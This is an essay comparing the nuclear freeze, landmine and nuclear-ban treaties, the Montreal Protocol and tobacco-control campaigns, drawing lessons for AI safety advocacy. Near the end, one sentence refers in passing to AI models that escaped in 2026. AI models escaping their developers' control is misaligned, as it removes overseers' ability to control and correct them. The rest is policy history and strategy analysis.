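Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes Forsberg's plan for the freeze campaign from 1980 to 1984. The campaign would win over peace groups, then churches, unions and professional associations, then middle America, and only then enter electoral politics. Local activists moved sooner, putting the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980. It won in 59 of 62 towns, in districts that also voted for Ronald Reagan. The campaign set up its headquarters in St. Louis instead of on the East Coast to look as mainstream as possible.

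Physicians for Social Responsibility and other expert groups warned the public what a nuclear war would do, while nuclear freeze activists took resolutions to town meetings, city councils and state legislatures. In June 1982, nearly a million people joined a rally in New York. That autumn, about a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze, and it won in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. Support averaged 72% across five polls in 1983. The AFL-CIO endorsed the freeze, as did every major religious body except the fundamentalist denominations.

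The Catholic bishops gave the movement much of its moral standing. They adopted a pastoral letter on nuclear weapons in May 1983 by 238 votes to 9, according to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*. The letter, *The Challenge of Peace* (National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1983), condemned any use of nuclear weapons against cities and accepted deterrence only as a step toward disarmament. It supported "immediate, bilateral verifiable agreements" to halt new weapons, in nearly the same words as Forsberg's proposal, but added that this was "not to be identified with any specific political initiative."

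The bishops also told Catholics that the letter's moral principles were binding but that its policy recommendations left room for disagreement. This let the bishops influence the debate without joining the campaign. AI safety advocates can probably expect something similar from church leaders, who may describe a danger clearly but decline to endorse a bill.

### How politicians absorbed the freeze

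Members of Congress took up the freeze before the campaign was ready. According to *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022), the campaign had little choice but to support the resolution that Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced in March 1982. Under a text in the Reagan Library's files (2021), the two governments would "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze, so they could have complied just by holding talks. Amendments then lengthened the resolution from 16 lines to 152. During the debate, Representative Leon Panetta told hawks and doves alike that "you can interpret anything you want in this resolution." The House passed it by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983, but it was nonbinding, and the Senate rejected a similar resolution.

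The Reagan White House tried to break up the nuclear freeze movement. In November 1982 Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start it, but the FBI's own report contradicted him. In the administration's files, Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, found plans to separate religious supporters from secular activists by talking about abortion and school prayer. Officials considered abortion a "public relations goldmine" that would divide the bishops. They also assumed that evangelical Christians would side with the president, but evangelicals, like other Americans, supported the freeze by three to one. The bishops' lopsided vote a few months later suggests that the plan didn't work on them.

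Reagan did better by borrowing the movement's language. He had been saying since April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In March 1983 he proposed a missile shield in space. Peterson considers this partly a response to the freeze movement, because it let Reagan promise protection without stopping the arms buildup. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan was by then campaigning for peace, and he won the election by a wide margin.

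Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that movements against nuclear weapons usually decline once the government seems able to manage the problem, even if politicians haven't solved it. People stop protesting, and the simple demand that held them together loses its urgency. A new AI agency or a voluntary agreement with developers could have the same effect, even if it did little to reduce the danger.

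### What did the freeze change?

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze, but Wittner thinks the movement pushed Reagan to reverse his nuclear policy and influenced the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who often met Western campaigners. Cortright, a peace scholar who took part in the movement, points out that the White House had softened its rhetoric and moved toward negotiation before Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

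Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit, because it had lost its strength before Reagan's reelection and didn't influence policy in his second term, when the main agreements came. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* accepts that Reagan co-opted the freeze but says he also sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and he and Gorbachev nearly agreed to do so in 1986.

The evidence is best for the smaller claim, that the freeze movement changed what Reagan said. He changed his language within weeks of the Senate announcement, and his aides' memos show how much the movement worried them. The arms treaties came years later and depended on a new Soviet leader, so the protesters' contribution to them is much harder to judge.

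The narrower campaign against the MX missile produced a result that is easier to measure. The US government wanted to build 200 of the missiles and move them around a huge area of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, Native American communities, environmentalists, taxpayer groups and the Mormon church helped defeat the basing plan. Peace groups then worked with the citizens' lobby Common Cause to oppose the program in Congress, which limited it to 50 missiles after years of votes. Cortright calls this a partial victory.

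The MX campaign is a useful precedent for AI safety advocates who work with opponents of data centers. Ranchers could have stopped caring about the missile once it was no longer planned for their land, but national groups already had a plan for the next stage and enough local supporters to lobby for it. The comparison has limits. Congress could refuse to pay for MX missiles, but it doesn't fund most frontier models in the first place. People in 1982 also knew what a nuclear bomb had done to Hiroshima, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still predictions.

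### Treaties without the main powers

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines chose to proceed without reluctant governments. Six organisations founded it in 1992, including Human Rights Watch and groups that provided medical care or artificial limbs to people injured by mines. They wanted a complete ban on mines that a person can set off by stepping on them. UN talks worked by consensus, so any military power could block a ban, and in 1996 they produced only modest restrictions.

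That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in a little over a year to sign a complete ban. The states that accepted wrote the treaty outside the UN talks. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed.

The political scientist Richard Price, in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), credits campaigners against landmines with shifting the burden of proof to the military. Armies had treated mines as ordinary weapons. Campaigners connected them to the older prohibition on weapons that kill indiscriminately, and generals then had to explain why they needed mines. AI red-line campaigns attempt the same shift when they ask developers to prove that a model is safe.

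Russia and China never joined either. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992 and used almost none for decades, so the campaign may have influenced a country that refused to sign. But the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 five European countries that fear Russia gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. A rule that most countries accept in peacetime can weaken quickly when some of them feel threatened.

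Campaigners for the nuclear-ban treaty used the same method against a weapon that its owners value far more. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and governments including Austria and Mexico emphasised what a nuclear explosion would do to people rather than the balance of power. In July 2017, 122 states voted for a complete ban. No state with nuclear weapons has joined, and the treaty hasn't eliminated any warheads.

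AI resembles the nuclear case more closely, because most frontier developers are in a few countries that believe they gain a great deal from them. A treaty among smaller states wouldn't bind those developers at home, but it could keep them from selling a prohibited model in the member states. That might matter to a company if the members included large markets. The landmine and nuclear bans couldn't put this commercial pressure on armies, which didn't depend on sales.

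### Bootleggers, Baptists and the ozone layer

The economist Bruce Yandle offered a theory of why some regulations attract both moral and commercial support. His example was the bans on Sunday alcohol sales that many southern American states once had. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because legal shops had to close. A politician could quote the Baptists' reasons in public and please both groups.

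Yandle was a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission when he wrote *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). The essay begins with companies that want protection from open competition, such as airlines whose executives missed government-controlled fares. He calls the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, but economists and lawyers have since applied it to subjects as different as antitrust and trade agreements.

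Baptists and bootleggers both want a ban on Sunday liquor sales, but for different reasons, so they may disagree about its details. A Baptist would like the police to arrest everyone who sells whiskey on a Sunday, while a bootlegger would like them to watch only the shops. When a company supports regulation, its allies can therefore learn more from the clauses it resists than from its public statements.

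The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known international example. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Scientists and environmental groups were the Baptists. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer with about a quarter of the market, was the leading bootlegger.

According to Smith (1998), DuPont led the industry's opposition to CFC cuts from 1975 to 1986 and denied that the science justified them. From 1986 to 1988, it lobbied governments to reach a binding agreement quickly and strengthen it. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international rules would create a better market for new chemicals. They also give weight to the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica and the threat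 of American regulation, so money alone doesn't explain the change.

DuPont had identified a leading substitute for CFCs in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. In 1988, the head of its CFC division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market." The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave other governments and producers a reason to join. Within a decade, production and use of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%.

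Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* finds little historical support for any step in the common account of the Montreal Protocol, in which scientists became certain, the public demanded action, governments signed the treaty, and companies then invented substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the treaty had set off the search for substitutes, while others think companies already had them. Both could be partly right, because a company can patent a substitute long before it can make enough to supply the world.

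Falkner (2005) notes that the treaty's success has led many people to see companies that favour regulation as a key to environmental agreements. But the alliance had drawbacks. DuPont's main substitute did not damage the ozone layer but turned out to be a strong greenhouse gas, and governments had to agree in 2016 to reduce that whole family of chemicals. Where substitutes were expensive, progress was much slower. American strawberry growers, for instance, won exemptions for years after the deadline to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer.

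AI regulation could have bootleggers too. Firms that audit models would gain from mandatory audits, and a large developer might welcome rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Critics suspect Anthropic of this motive. But DuPont could support ending CFCs because they were a small part of its business and it expected to sell the replacements. More capable models are most of a frontier developer's business, and it has no replacement for them. So companies may help pass rules on testing and disclosure, but AI safety advocates shouldn't count on them to support a lasting limit on training.

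### How tobacco control split

By 1997, American states were suing cigarette companies for the cost of treating sick smokers, and leaked documents had shown how much the companies knew about addiction. Liggett, a small manufacturer, had already settled separately from the others. On June 20 that year, the largest companies and a group of state attorneys general announced a deal that needed Congress's approval.

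| What the companies would accept | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| Payments of $368.5 billion over 25 years | A yearly limit on damages |
| Regulation of cigarettes by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No punitive damages for past conduct |
| Strict limits on advertising | An end to class-action lawsuits |
| Penalties if smoking among teenagers didn't fall enough | Far more predictable costs |

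Health groups had opposed the tobacco companies for decades, but now they had to decide whether to accept limits on lawsuits in exchange for regulation. Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had taken part in the negotiations because he thought regulation would save lives that lawsuits might never save. The American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Medical Association joined his group in a coalition that was willing to consider some legal protection for the companies if the health measures were strong enough.

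The American Lung Association, Public Citizen and many local activists formed a rival coalition that rejected any immunity. They thought lawsuits had forced the companies to negotiate, and that giving up the right to sue would remove the main deterrent to misconduct. Many were also angry that one advocate had negotiated privately for a movement that hadn't chosen him. Two of the country's most trusted figures on smoking, former surgeon general C. Everett Koop and former FDA commissioner David Kessler, criticised the deal as too weak.

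Senator John McCain's bill to carry out the settlement became tougher as it moved through the Senate. It would have raised the price of cigarettes by $1.10 a pack, and senators removed most of the tobacco companies' protection from lawsuits. The companies then withdrew their support and spent about $40 million on advertisements calling the bill a tax increase. In June 1998, 57 senators voted to end debate, three fewer than the bill needed.

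The states settled without Congress that November. They got $206 billion and some limits on advertising, but no FDA regulation. Allan Brandt, a historian of medicine, describes the agreement in *The Cigarette Century* (2007) as a surprising victory for the industry. Michael Pertschuk, a veteran of the campaign, argues in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001) that the movement missed a historic opportunity because of infighting. He blames leaders who couldn't recognise when they had won enough.

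The groups that refused the 1997 deal can cite the 2009 law in which Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco without granting the immunity that the companies had wanted. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law, while competitors complained that its advertising limits would protect Philip Morris's lead, as Yandle might have predicted. But the law came 12 years after the original deal, and some people who started smoking in those years might not have done so under stricter rules. Nobody can know whether Congress would have passed the 1997 terms if every health group had supported them.

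A similar bargain could easily divide an AI coalition. Suppose developers accepted licences and government inspections in return for protection from lawsuits. Some AI safety advocates would be tempted, because a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late, but parents suing chatbot companies would lose their main source of power. The current dispute over giving up state authority in exchange for federal rules has the same structure. Tobacco advocates might have avoided some of the bitterness if they had agreed beforehand which protections they would not trade away and who could negotiate on their behalf.

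### The WHO convention

The movement was more united when governments negotiated the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Hundreds of organisations worked through a single alliance, and many African and Asian governments wanted a stronger text than the United States did. Countries adopted the treaty in May 2003. It commits members to large health warnings, protection from smoke in public places and, where their constitutions allow it, a complete ban on advertising. It also requires them to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests.

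In 1997, US tobacco campaigners split over whether to accept limits on lawsuits against the industry in exchange for regulation. That question hardly arose in the negotiations for the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, because campaigners had no lawsuits to bargain with. More than 180 countries and the European Union have joined the treaty. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

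It's less clear how much the convention reduced smoking. In a 2019 study in the medical journal BMJ, Steven Hoffman and colleagues compared cigarette consumption before and after 2003 and found no evidence that the convention had sped up the worldwide decline. Consumption fell faster than expected in rich countries but rose in poorer ones, where companies were looking for new customers. Nearly every government has signed the convention, but it depends on each of them to pass and enforce its own laws.

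Cigarettes also differ from AI in ways that made agreement easier. By 2003, scientists had overwhelming evidence that smoking was harmful, and no government believed that its security depended on outcompeting its rivals in tobacco.

### Where the cases agree and disagree

| Campaign | Did the main powers accept the demand? | What part did companies play? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | No, though both later reduced their weapons | Weapons makers lobbied for the MX missile |
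| Landmine treaty | No | Few had much to lose |
| Nuclear-ban treaty | No | Little, since governments own the weapons |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | DuPont first opposed it, then supported it |
| 1997 tobacco settlement | Congress did not pass it | They negotiated it, then abandoned it |
| WHO tobacco convention | Mostly, but the United States never ratified | Governments tried to limit their influence |

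All these campaigns began with a demand that an ordinary person could repeat, and most struggled when someone had to turn that demand into detailed rules. Events outside the campaigners' control also helped, such as Reagan's careless talk of nuclear war, the ozone hole and the leaked tobacco documents. Campaigners could use these events because they already had organisations and proposals. The AI models that escaped in 2026 gave AI safety advocates a similar opportunity.

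Working with industry had mixed results in these campaigns. DuPont's support helped the ozone treaty, but negotiating with tobacco companies divided the health groups that had long opposed them. The results probably differed because DuPont could make money from the solution, whereas cigarette makers wanted to keep selling the product that caused the harm.

The campaigns also support different conclusions about whether to wait for powerful countries. The landmine campaign achieved a lot without them, but a nuclear freeze without the Soviet Union or the United States would have been meaningless. For AI, smaller countries could start by regulating what companies sell in their markets, while a limit on training would need the United States and China.

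Party politics makes the older cases an uncertain guide. The freeze won in towns that voted for Reagan, and a Republican senator co-sponsored it. Meyer warns that support from one American party may now produce opposition from the other, as happened with climate policy. AI safety advocates may also have less time than these campaigns had. Even the landmine campaign, the fastest to win a treaty, took about five years, and it asked armies to give up a weapon that most could do without.
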